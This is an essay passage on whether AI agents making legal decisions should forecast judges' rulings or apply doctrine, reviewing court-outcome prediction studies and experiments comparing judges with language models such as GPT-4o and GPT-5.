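The Supreme Court hears a tiny and unrepresentative share of legal disputes. *Large-Language Memorization During the Classification of United States Supreme Court Cases* (2025) reports 7,000 to 8,000 new filings a year. The Court issued full opinions in 58 cases in the 2024–25 term, according to *The Statistics* (2025) in the *Harvard Law Review*. That is less than 1% of a typical year's filings, and those filings are a small fraction of the disputes lower courts decide.

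George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 why even ordinary lawsuits tend to be uncertain. Suppose a plaintiff claims $10,000, a trial would cost each side $2,000, and both sides think she has a 90% chance of winning. After costs, she expects to gain $7,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $11,000. Both would do better to settle for any amount between those figures. With these costs, a trial makes financial sense only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chances is more than 40 percentage points higher than the defendant's. Two informed people are unlikely to disagree that much about a clear case. The disputes that reach judgment should therefore tend to be close, with each side winning about half the time.

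Lawyers call this the selection effect. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer used it to argue that people who study only decided cases will think the law much less certain than it is. For example, the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35, so nobody asks the courts whether a 20-year-old qualifies, and a Supreme Court forecaster never sees that question. The justices decide cases that the parties failed to settle, that lower courts have often disagreed about, and that the justices themselves chose to hear. Legal texts unsurprisingly give limited help with such cases.

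Stiglitz used his model to test the theory on the Supreme Court. Researchers usually count how often plaintiffs win, but a 50% win rate could come from a mixture of sure wins and sure losses, so he looked at the probabilities his model gave before each ruling. They clustered a little above 50%, with an average of 65% for reversal, and few cases looked hopeless for either side. He attributes the tilt towards reversal to the justices' preference for taking cases where they want to correct the lower court. However, a model with little predictive power would also give middling probabilities, even if many of the cases were easy. Someone who knew only that the Court reverses in 73% of cases could give every case that figure and be perfectly calibrated.

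The theory also assumes that both sides have about the same amount at stake. A defendant facing prison may pursue a weak argument that a company would abandon. That could help explain why Stiglitz's model did worst in criminal procedure, where it got six of the ten cases right.

The selection effect limits what realists can conclude from Supreme Court cases, but it doesn't prove them wrong about everyday law. A tenant may pay his rent because the lease requires it, or because he expects to lose in court if he doesn't. Either motive keeps the dispute out of court, so the absence of litigation doesn't show which one he has. The effect matters more for the practical question of what an AI agent needs to know. An agent at a benefits agency will mostly handle claims that nobody would take to the Supreme Court, so poor results from legal analysis in that court are weak evidence about its value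 when a claimant files a form late.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Unanimous Supreme Court decisions could help test whether forecasting requires knowing the law. In 2024–25 the justices agreed 9–0 in 23 of Stiglitz's 56 cases, despite their political differences. A defender of doctrine would say the law was clear enough to overcome those differences, while a realist could say the justices had no strong preferences or happened to share them. Stiglitz's model and the human crowd each predicted 87% of these outcomes correctly, but we can't tell from this which information they relied on. Researchers could train one model on the parties, the subject and the justices' records, and another on the same data plus the statutes, precedents and briefs. If legal materials decide such cases, the second model should do clearly better on unanimous decisions that go against the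 justices' usual politics, such as *Thompson*.

The same comparison would be more informative in lower courts, where judges have less choice about which cases they hear and higher courts' precedents bind them. If the legal texts didn't improve forecasts even where a precedent directly applied, the realist view would hold well beyond the Supreme Court. If they improved forecasts a great deal there but very little at the Supreme Court, the selection effect would be the better explanation. Lera and colleagues' forecasts of American civil cases don't settle this, because their model combined the text of the filings with the past results of judges and law firms.

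Even lower courts hear only the disputes that people bring to them. For an AI agent that decides benefits claims, the best evidence would come from a random sample of an agency's decisions, including those that nobody contested. Experienced judges could rule on each claim without knowing what the agency had decided, and researchers could then compare forecasts of those rulings made with and without the legal sources. If a model given only the claimant's age, the local office and the judge's record predicted the rulings as well as one also given the statute and the precedents, realists would have far stronger evidence than Supreme Court cases can provide.

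## Do better legal reasons give better forecasts? Evidence from the European Court of Human Rights

Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights present the facts and the legal arguments in separate sections, so researchers can test which better predicts the outcome. The court also publishes some documents years before it rules, which lets researchers compare forecasts made from those documents with predictions based on the finished judgment. In 2026, researchers had law students rate a language model's legal reasoning about the court's cases, then checked whether the higher-rated answers were also more accurate.

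### Which complaints reach judgment

The court sits in Strasbourg and hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that protects civil and political rights. Nearly all complaints come from individuals, who must first try their own country's courts. Most fail early because they don't meet formal requirements, such as the time limit. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications and gave 891 judgments on the merits, according to *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016). A committee of three judges can decide complaints that settled case law covers, and a chamber of seven hears most of the others. The chamber always includes the judge from the accused state.

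This filtering removes many weak complaints, and most published judgments find a violation. Researchers at the University of Groningen collected 1,400 cases on Article 13, the right to an effective remedy. The court had found a violation in 1,230 of them, so a program that always guessed "violation" would have been right 88% of the time.

A model can therefore score well overall and still fail to recognise lawful conduct. In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022), a leading model had an F1 score of about 75 out of 100 on claims that succeeded but only about 10 on claims that failed, which was worse than random guessing. Macro-F1 is the average of these separate scores. An AI agent would need to do well on both, because it has to know which acts are legal as well as which are not.

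### Predicting outcomes from word patterns

Aletras and colleagues avoided the majority baseline problem by choosing equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so that guessing would be right half the time. They used 584 cases: 250 about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3), 80 about fair trials (Article 6) and 254 about private and family life (Article 8). They deleted the part of each judgment that contains the result. Then they counted how often the most common words and phrases appeared, and grouped phrases that tend to occur in the same cases into 30 topics.

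A linear classifier gave each phrase or topic a positive weight if it pointed towards a violation and a negative weight if it pointed the other way. To predict a case, it added up the weights of the phrases or topics in the text. The researchers trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every case. The best version combined the topics with the description of the events behind the complaint, and predicted 79% of cases correctly on average.

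Predictions based only on the judgment's description of events were 76% accurate, the highest figure for any single section. Those based only on the section on the law, which contains the parties' arguments and the court's reasons, were 62% accurate. Aletras and colleagues thought this gave some support to legal realism, which they describe as the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and much less to legal rules. They added that cases reaching this court may be ones in which the law is unclear, so the result might not hold for lower courts.

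The inference is also weak because legal rules themselves make outcomes depend on facts. In cases about a thirty-day deadline, the statute is always the same and only the filing dates differ. A program could use the dates to predict the outcomes, but the text of the statute wouldn't help it, even if every judge applied the statute perfectly. The classifier likewise compared cases under the same article of the Convention, so the facts should have predicted the outcomes well whether or not the judges followed the law.

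Another, simpler explanation for the legal section's low score is that the section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases, so the classifier had no legal text to learn from in those cases. Aletras and colleagues attribute the gaps to complaints that the court had declared inadmissible, which they counted as non-violations. But only 292 cases were non-violations, so at least 68 judgments that found a violation must have lacked the section too.

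Some of the patterns the classifier found match what lawyers already knew. Under Article 3, for example, it associated words about long prison sentences with findings of no violation, and the court usually rejects complaints about such sentences. The classifier could use this pattern without any account of why those complaints fail, but a lawyer who knew the reason could also recognise when a complaint about an unusual sentence might succeed.

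*The Judge Variable* (2025) recounts that other researchers criticised the small sample and could not reproduce the result. A later team split about 11,000 cases into training and test sets for neural networks and reported scores of up to 82%. But the larger sample didn't solve the main problem with this research, which was where the facts came from.

### Facts written after the decision

The court's own staff draft the facts section during the proceedings but don't finalise it until the judges have decided, as T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*. Suppose a prisoner complains about his cell. A court that has decided in his favour may describe the damp and the lack of daylight at length, while one that has decided against him may mention his daily exercise and visits from a doctor. Both descriptions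 could be true, but either would help a program guess the result.

Aletras and colleagues acknowledged this risk. They argued that the court usually relies on the facts found by national courts, has to appear neutral, and describes events that the parties seldom dispute. So they used published judgments as a rough substitute for the applications and written arguments, which they couldn't obtain. Medvedeva and McBride reject this substitution in *Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023). They argue that facts emerge during a case, as each side answers the other and witnesses change their stories, and that a court then keeps only the facts that matter under the rules it applies. A judgment's statement of facts is therefore partly a product of legal reasoning.

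In *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (2022), Masha Medvedeva and two co-authors separate three tasks that researchers had all called prediction:

- Outcome identification means finding the verdict in a judgment that states it. A program that reads "the court finds a violation of Article 8" and records a violation is doing this.
- Outcome-based categorisation means sorting finished judgments by result after removing the verdict. Aletras and colleagues were trying to do this.
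- Outcome forecasting means predicting a ruling from documents that existed before the court made it.

Only forecasting would help an agent that has to act before any court has ruled. Categorisation can still show which words and facts are associated with which results, but a program's accuracy at categorisation is not a measure of how well it would forecast.

### How much accuracy disappears in a real forecast

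In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured the difference by giving programs two descriptions of the same cases. One was the facts section of the final judgment. The other was a "communicated case", a document the court sends to the accused government, often years before it rules. This document summarises the applicant's complaint and lists questions about it for the government to answer.

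The researchers tested three programs: a linear classifier like the one from 2016 and two language models based on BERT, an older design from Google. They trained each program on earlier cases and tested it on rulings from the following year. The table shows the accuracy of the best program for each kind of document, along with the share of cases in which "violation" was the right answer.

| Year of ruling | Cases tested | Always guessing "violation" | Best program, facts from the judgment | Best program, document from before the ruling |
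|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 519 | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| 2019 | 540 | 58% | 92% | 67% |
| 2020 | 509 | 67% | 62% | 65% |

In 2018 and 2019, most of the programs' advantage over the majority baseline disappeared when they made real forecasts. For the 2019 rulings, one of the BERT models fell from a macro-F1 of 0.92 to 0.64. Oddly, accuracy for 2020 fell sharply even with the facts from the judgment, and Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause but found none. Always guessing "violation" that year would have beaten every program on either kind of document. The comparison puts the programs at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers trained them on equal numbers of both outcomes, so they could not learn that violations are more common.

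Outcomes leaking into the facts section probably don't explain the whole drop. The programs also had less information, because a communicated case contains only the applicant's side. Watson and colleagues, whose tribunal models still worked without the most obvious giveaways, make the same point. The shorter length of communicated cases doesn't seem to be the reason, because shortening the facts sections to match barely changed the linear classifier's scores.

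The BERT models usually did much better than the linear classifier when given the facts from the judgment, but no better when given the earlier documents. If their advantage came from a better understanding of the law, it should have appeared with both kinds of document. It may have come largely from detecting patterns in how judges describe a case they have already decided.

Forecasts also get worse as the law changes. The Groningen researchers had earlier built a simple classifier that was right about 75% of the time across nine articles of the Convention. For the three articles with the most data, it was right 77% of the time when the training and test cases came from the same mix of years. When the researchers trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones, accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and was lower when the gap was longer. The training sets for the longest gap were also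 much smaller, which probably explains some of the drop.

An agent that reasons from doctrine can adapt faster when the law changes. If the court's seventeen-judge Grand Chamber announces a new test for searches of mobile phones, the agent can apply it the next day. A program that learns only from patterns in past outcomes needs many new cases before its forecasts change. A language model could avoid this delay by reading the new ruling before making a forecast, but it would then be using legal reasoning to predict.

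*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a public website that uses communicated cases to forecast rulings in pending cases and compares its forecasts with the actual rulings. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, warns that lawyers who rely on such forecasts may base their strategy on something other than the legal merits. An AI agent could make the same mistake. Medvedeva (2022) argues in *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* that predicting decisions and making them are very different processes, but an agent that stops a benefits payment because of a forecast does both at once.

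### Cues that no lawyer could cite

The Groningen researchers also trained a classifier on only the surnames of the judges hearing each case. It was right 65% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This looks like strong evidence that the outcome depends on who the judges are.

But the surnames also indicate roughly when the court heard the case and usually which country the complaint is against, because the judge from that country always sits in the chamber. Some countries lose certain kinds of case much more often than others, so the classifier may have learned about countries and periods as well as judges. The researchers also recorded only the chamber's decision, not how each judge voted. An experiment comparing different judges hearing similar complaints against the same country would be better evidence of the judges' influence.

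T.Y.S.S and colleagues found cues that were even less relevant. They trained a model on the facts sections of about 7,000 cases to predict whether the court had found any violation. More than a third of the training cases were inadmissible complaints that the dataset labelled as non-violations, and nearly all of these began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Other judgments gave that information in an earlier section, which the dataset left out, so the word "represented" became a sign that the applicant had lost. When the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case with a violation, the model changed its prediction.

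Paragraph numbers were another cue. The facts sections of inadmissible cases had lower paragraph numbers because no other section came before them. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the model's macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.51. A model trained without the numbers scored 0.83. The first model had therefore relied on a meaningless cue even though the text contained more useful information.

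T.Y.S.S and colleagues then tried to stop the model from using such cues. An expert on the court reviewed a list of predictive words and marked those with no legal relevance. The researchers trained extra components to guess those words, the accused state and the length of the text from the model's internal representation of a case. They then adjusted the model so that these guesses would fail while it still predicted the outcome accurately. A developer who wanted constrained prediction could use the same technique to keep a model from relying on a judge's known sympathies, if someone could first identify them in the data.

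To test whether the corrected model relied more on legally relevant facts, the researchers compared the paragraphs that most influenced it with those the expert had chosen. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, they checked how many of the model's top five matched. The overlap was 30% for the original model and 34% for the corrected one, compared with 28% expected by chance. The correction brought the model slightly closer to the expert's choices but did not improve its predictions, as its macro-F1 stayed at about 0.82. The sample was small and relied on one expert's judgment, so this is weak evidence about legal reasoning in general.

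Researchers disagree about whether a model should be given the name of the accused country. T.Y.S.S and colleagues treat the name as a distraction, because a judge must not rule against a state merely because of which state it is. Medvedeva and colleagues keep it in their forecasting models because some countries are notorious for certain violations and the judges know this too. The country can also be a proxy for a relevant fact. If a state's prisons are severely overcrowded, a complaint about its cells is more likely to be true. A constrained predictor should count the overcrowding but not a general dislike of the government, and the two can't be separated using the country's name alone.

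### Rating the reasons and the predictions separately

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that, unlike these programs, wrote legal arguments. They used 30 cases on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression, and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's second most capable model. For each case, they gave the model the facts and the relevant national law, as the judgment set them out, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. The model had to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation.

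The court usually decides Article 10 cases in four steps. It asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. In the last step, the court weighs the person's freedom against the state's reasons.

The researchers used three prompts. A plain prompt asked for an assessment and a decision without explaining how to reason. An expert prompt set out the four steps in detail, as a legal scholar on the team had described them. For the third prompt, the model first read the court's official guide to Article 10 and worked out a method from it.

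Three senior law students rated answers for 22 of the cases. They saw two answers at a time, next to the court's own reasoning. They noted whether each answer included each of the four steps and rated how comprehensive the step was from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated how concise each answer was.

| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
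| Plain | 3.95 | 3.87 | 0.82 |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 4.38 | 0.77 |
| Method drawn from the official guide | 4.22 | 4.10 | 0.77 |
| Always guessing "violation" | – | – | 0.77 |

The expert prompt produced the best-rated reasoning but no better predictions. Both guided prompts led to 17 correct predictions in 22 cases, the same number as always guessing "violation", and the plain prompt led to 18. Across the rated answers from all three prompts, comprehensiveness and correctness were almost uncorrelated (0.08). Average comprehensiveness was 4.27 for answers with a correct prediction and 4.20 for answers with a wrong one.

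### How much 22 cases can show

The difference between 0.82 and 0.77 is one case, so it is not evidence that guidance made the predictions worse. The sample is also too small to rule out a benefit. If a model gets 17 of 22 cases right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 57% to 90%. Better reasoning could improve forecasts by five or even ten percentage points without this experiment detecting it. Only five of the cases were non-violations, and a model can beat the majority baseline only by predicting some of those correctly.

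The correlation has similar limits. It came from 60 rated answers, but many concerned the same cases. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare with the predictions. The students usually gave scores within a point of each other, but with most ratings so high, they agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. The ranking of the three prompts is more reliable, because all three students put the expert prompt first and the plain prompt last.

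The experiment also tested categorisation rather than forecasting, because the facts came from finished judgments. The list of precedents gave the model further help, since the court had chosen them to support its decision, and about half of the cases might have been in the model's training data. All of this should have made the task easier than a real forecast, yet the model did not meaningfully beat the majority baseline. More capable models now exist and might do better.

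### Why fuller reasons might not help

The experiment gives little support to the legal realist view that judges' sympathies decide a case and the legal reasons come afterwards. That view would explain the result, since a better account of the reasons wouldn't help anyone predict the ruling, but the experiment didn't test a model that knew the judges' sympathies. It also measured how fully an answer covered the court's steps, not whether it weighed the facts correctly, so an answer could cover all four steps in detail and still go wrong at the one that decides the case.

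The model's mistakes fit this second explanation. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that staff could not reasonably check large amounts of such material for hidden messages, and ruled for the state. The model's answers missed this practical point, and the students gave them low marks for the final step. With the expert prompt, the model also wrote that its analysis "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful, but moved to the next step without deciding the issue. Raina and colleagues note that the parties had not disputed lawfulness, a fact not available to the model.

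Across all the cases, the students found the most serious weaknesses in the final step. This step is also the hardest to improve with a prompt, because an instruction to weigh freedom against security doesn't determine how much weight each deserves. If future models weigh such interests better, their reasons and their forecasts could improve together. To test this, researchers would need several hundred documents written before the rulings, split evenly between the two outcomes, and experts who rated the reasoning without knowing who had won.

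In the meantime, a developer can't use one score as a substitute for the other, because an agent may predict rulings accurately but give poor reasons to the people it affects, or write thorough reasons but be wrong about what a court would do. The developer also can't easily have another AI system rate the reasons. Raina and colleagues had three language models rate the same answers as the students. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, but their comprehensiveness scores for individual answers correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

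An agent that learns from this court's cases might also learn to predict a violation every time, as the majority baseline does. Suppose a prison service uses an AI agent to decide whether to hold back items of mail, and 5% of the prison's decisions to hold mail back are unlawful. An agent that always predicted a violation would be right in 77% of the Article 10 cases but in only 5% of the prison's, and it would let every item through, however dangerous. The 77% applies only to complaints that survived the court's filtering, so a forecaster would need to learn how often violations occur among the prison's everyday decisions, most of which no court reviews. The four-step test applies to all of those decisions, whether or not a prisoner complains.

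## When likely rulings and precedent differ: experiments on judges and language models

In the benefits example, an appellate precedent favours the claimant, but the judges' sympathies make a ruling for the agency more likely. Court records rarely show how often this happens, because no two cases have the same facts and judges seldom admit to sympathies. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving many judges the same invented case and changing a few details. If changing a legally irrelevant detail affects the rulings but changing the precedent does not, an accurate prediction of the ruling will often differ from a correct reading of the law. Researchers have also run two of these experiments with language models in place of judges.

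### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war-crimes tribunal. They adapted the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav general whose army supported another army that killed civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The judges had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

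Some judges received a real earlier ruling by the tribunal's appeals chamber that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction. The others received a real earlier ruling that it was necessary, which supported reversal. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, while Borislav Vuković publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The evidence about the crimes stayed almost the same.

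The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the defendant's character had a large one. Judges upheld one man's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would matter more.

*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared how 31 judges and 91 students from elite American law schools decided the same appeal. The students' decisions depended on the precedent but not on sympathy. Legal scholars would call this formalism, which means deciding from the legal sources alone.

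### GPT-4o as judge and as forecaster

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. (Eric Posner is a Chicago law professor, not the judge Richard Posner who defended breaking contracts.) They ran each of the four versions 25 times, for 100 decisions. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it received summaries of those, along with the full text of the agreed facts and both sides' briefs.

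In a separate test, they asked GPT-4o to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, with GPT-4o's forecasts converted to percentages.

| Version of the appeal | Judges | Students | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o's forecast of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% | 72% |
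| Sympathetic defendant, precedent against conviction | 83% | 60% | 80% | 72% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent for conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% | 72% |
| Unsympathetic defendant, precedent against conviction | 88% | 61% | 72% | 68% |

When GPT-4o acted as a judge, the precedent affected its rulings, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. It differed most from the human judges when a precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges did.

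GPT-4o did not follow precedent strictly, though. When the precedent favored reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs. Posner and Saran suspect the model is biased towards affirming, since appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review. A benefits agent with a similar bias might approve most of what its agency wanted to do, even when a precedent forbade it.

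When asked to forecast the judges' decisions, GPT-4o predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold the conviction in every version, while the judges' actual rate ranged from 40% to 100%. Its average forecast of 71% was close to the judges' overall rate of about 74%. Most judges reversed the conviction in only one version, where the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent favored conviction. An agent that relied on GPT-4o's forecasts would have expected a court to uphold the conviction in that version too.

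So a model can apply precedent, at least roughly, and still forecast judges badly. But the forecasting test was demanding. The prompt was about appeals judges at the international tribunal, but the real participants were American federal judges. The prompt also included no record of earlier votes like the one Stiglitz's Supreme Court forecaster had learned from. The law professors in the survey also failed to predict how the judges would behave.

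### Attempts to make the model more like the judges

In one of several other prompts, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same. The defendant's character still made no significant difference, but the effect of precedent disappeared. The model's output described Horvat's reconciliation work as irrelevant to his guilt.

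In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4o the version with a sympathetic defendant and a precedent for conviction, and told it to decide as a legal realist. It upheld the conviction every time. It discussed the realities of modern warfare in its explanation, but only to justify the result that the precedent already supported. Although the model could describe how a judge with a different philosophy might rule, it didn't rule that way when told to adopt that philosophy.

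The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. By their description, the model then agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did. Yet they say that this brought the model closer to the judges.

They also repeated the original experiment 14 times with other models and different randomness settings. In 12 of these tests, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. The exceptions were the two tests of GPT-4.1, which at one setting tended to decide against the precedent. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33. A model that followed the precedent in every run would have differed from each group by about as much, so Gemini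 3 Pro seems to have been much more formalist than GPT-4o.

A few models did respond to sympathy. Llama 4 Scout did so at both settings and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded at one setting but in the opposite direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about the defendant because it worked from summaries. This explanation is doubtful because those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

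### A car accident and two states' laws

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, tested 61 federal judges on a case much closer to their usual work than a war-crimes appeal. A woman suffered severe injuries while a friend was driving her, and a court valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law limited such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law set no limit. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

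Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, which uses a rule: one fact, the place of the accident, determines which state's law applies. The others imagined that they sat in South Dakota, which uses a standard that requires judges to weigh several connections and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers took this standard to favour the state where both people lived at the time. They always put the accident in one state and the homes in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota law led to opposite answers. They also varied which of the two people was more sympathetic.

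The judges reached the answer the researchers considered correct 52% of the time, and sympathy had no detectable effect. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5, which reached that answer in all 200 runs.

The 52% figure combines quite different results for the rule and the standard.

| Where the judge sat | What the law required, according to the researchers | Judges who followed it |
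|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law, with the limit | 3 of 5 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska law, without the limit | 7 of 8 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas law, with the limit | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law, without the limit | 16 of 25 |

Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges followed the law. Under South Dakota's standard, only 22 of 48 did. Far more judges received the South Dakota version, so the overall 52% mostly reflects how judges handled the standard. It doesn't show that federal judges ignore a plain rule half the time. The Wyoming group was so small that the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

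Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Judges applying it must consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, as well as where the parties lived. One judge who chose Kansas law pointed out that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all happened in Kansas. A lawyer could disagree with that argument and still recognise it as legal reasoning. If the argument is acceptable, GPT-5's perfect score shows that it agreed with the researchers' reading of an unclear standard, and some of the judges' "errors" were reasonable decisions.

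Gemini 3 Pro also reached the expected answer every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92% of the time, and GPT-4o 90%. Two older models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, scored 50%. GPT-4.1 ignored which state's rule applied and always chose the law of the state where the parties had lived. That was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so testing the model only on South Dakota cases would not have revealed the problem.

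### What written opinions leave out

None of the 31 judges in the war-crimes experiment mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it was the factor that influenced their decisions. They wrote about the precedent, the statute and sometimes policy. According to Posner and Saran, 61% of the judges' explanations cited precedent, which had no measurable effect on their rulings. Someone who read only the explanations would have wrongly concluded that precedent influenced the rulings and sympathy did not.

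Language models learn about courts largely from what judges and commentators write. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law, in which judges simply apply the rules. Textbooks often describe law this way too. If he is right, training a model on more of this writing will teach it to write like a judge but not what influences judges' decisions. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99 of its 100 explanations, more often than the human participants did.

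The explanation is plausible but unproven. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may have trained their models to respect the law. Comparing models trained on different texts could help distinguish between these explanations, but neither experiment did this.

The outcomes of cases are more reliable evidence of what influences judges than the written opinions are. If judges tend to favour remorseful defendants, a model trained on facts and outcomes could learn this even if no judge wrote it down. As with the European cases, the model would need descriptions of the facts that did not come from the judgments. Even then, the outcomes alone wouldn't show whether the judges felt sorry for the defendants or thought that remorse was legally relevant. Omissions from opinions matter less for constrained prediction, which uses only considerations that judges could defend openly.

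A model's explanations can be incomplete in the same way. When GPT-4o answered as a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers, but its explanations never mentioned this. An official who reads a benefits agent's reasons therefore can't be sure that those reasons produced the decision. A better check would be to change a detail that should not matter, such as the claimant's job, and run the case again. In the car-accident experiment, at least one judge came close to admitting that sympathy might matter, calling the difference between the two possible awards a "non-legal" thought and adding "I know, I know".

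### Unstable answers and skilled advocates

The experiments test whether a model follows the law, but a doctrinal agent should also answer the same question the same way each time. Posner and Saran reran their GPT-4o experiment with the same inputs and the same seed numbers, which are supposed to make the output repeatable. The overall pattern held, but 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

Other researchers have found more serious instability. *Silicon Formalism*, by Posner and Saran, describes experiments in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked three models which side should win in legal disputes. The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and some did so for up to half of the questions. Posner and Saran also cite Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, which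 found that answers depend heavily on how a question is phrased and that models often disagree with each other.

GPT-5's 200 correct answers don't refute these findings. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested older models on appeals that had divided the judges, while the car-accident case was designed to have a definite answer. GPT-5 still made no errors when told that it was in an experiment, but that was one change of wording in one case. Choi also objects that many runs of one model are more like repeated answers from one person than a survey of many people. Posner and Saran agree, and say they wanted to measure the model's average response.

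Instability is especially a problem when a user wants permission for something illegal. Suppose a benefits agent wrongly agrees to stop a payment in one run out of five. If the runs are independent, an official who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. A developer could prevent this by having the agent record its first answer and explain any change. Asking for a forecast instead of a legal opinion wouldn't remove the problem, because forecasts can also vary from run to run.

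A user can also change an agent's answer by arguing well. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. They designed an experiment using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each of which had divided the judges. One group of language models writes arguments of varying quality for each side, and another group decides the cases. If the decision changes when a stronger advocate replaces a weaker one, the decision depends partly on advocacy as well as the law and the facts.

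Earlier research that Suttle and Lillis cite found that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, and that models change their answers more easily on subjective questions than on objective ones. That suggests an agent will be easiest to sway with clever arguments where the law is unclear, which is also where a reliable method matters most. In court, the other side can answer a weak argument, but a benefits agent will often receive arguments only from the agency. A developer should therefore test it with skilled arguments from one side alone, and could also have a second model argue for the claimant before the agent decides.

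### How far the results apply to real courts

The war-crimes experiment had only 31 judges, an average of fewer than eight for each version. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent opposed it than when the precedent supported it. Neither respect for precedent nor sympathy easily explains this result, which may be chance. Three judges wrote reasons for upholding the conviction but marked their decision as a reversal. Spamann and Klöhn corrected these votes, and the table above uses the corrected data.

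*Judges in the Lab* (2021) reduces the concern about sample size. In this larger experiment, 299 judges from seven countries, including China, France, Germany and India, decided an international criminal appeal and chose a prison sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect. The estimated effects of the defendant's legally irrelevant characteristics and of arbitrary suggestions about sentence length were larger. The results were similar in common-law countries and in countries such as France and Germany, where precedent traditionally has less authority.

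The precedents in these appeals also didn't bind the judges, a problem that adding more judges doesn't solve. In the original experiment, the precedent came from the tribunal's own appeals chamber, whose role the judges were playing, so a judge could reject it after careful thought without disobeying anyone. In the benefits example, the precedent comes from a higher court, and a trial judge who ignores it can expect the claimant to win on appeal. Judges may therefore disregard binding precedent less often than the experiments suggest.

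The judges also worked under artificial conditions. They had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their decisions. A judge might also have thought that a remorseful general was less likely to have intended the crimes, which would make the general's remorse legally relevant. Posner and Saran acknowledge this possibility, but no judge gave it as a reason.

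Sympathy had a large effect in the war-crimes appeal and no detectable effect in the car-accident case, so a developer shouldn't assume that it explains most rulings. There is more consistent evidence that legal materials influence judges less than lawyers expect. Neither kind of experiment shows how often judges' sympathies would override a clear and binding precedent in an ordinary benefits case.

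### Were the judges wrong?

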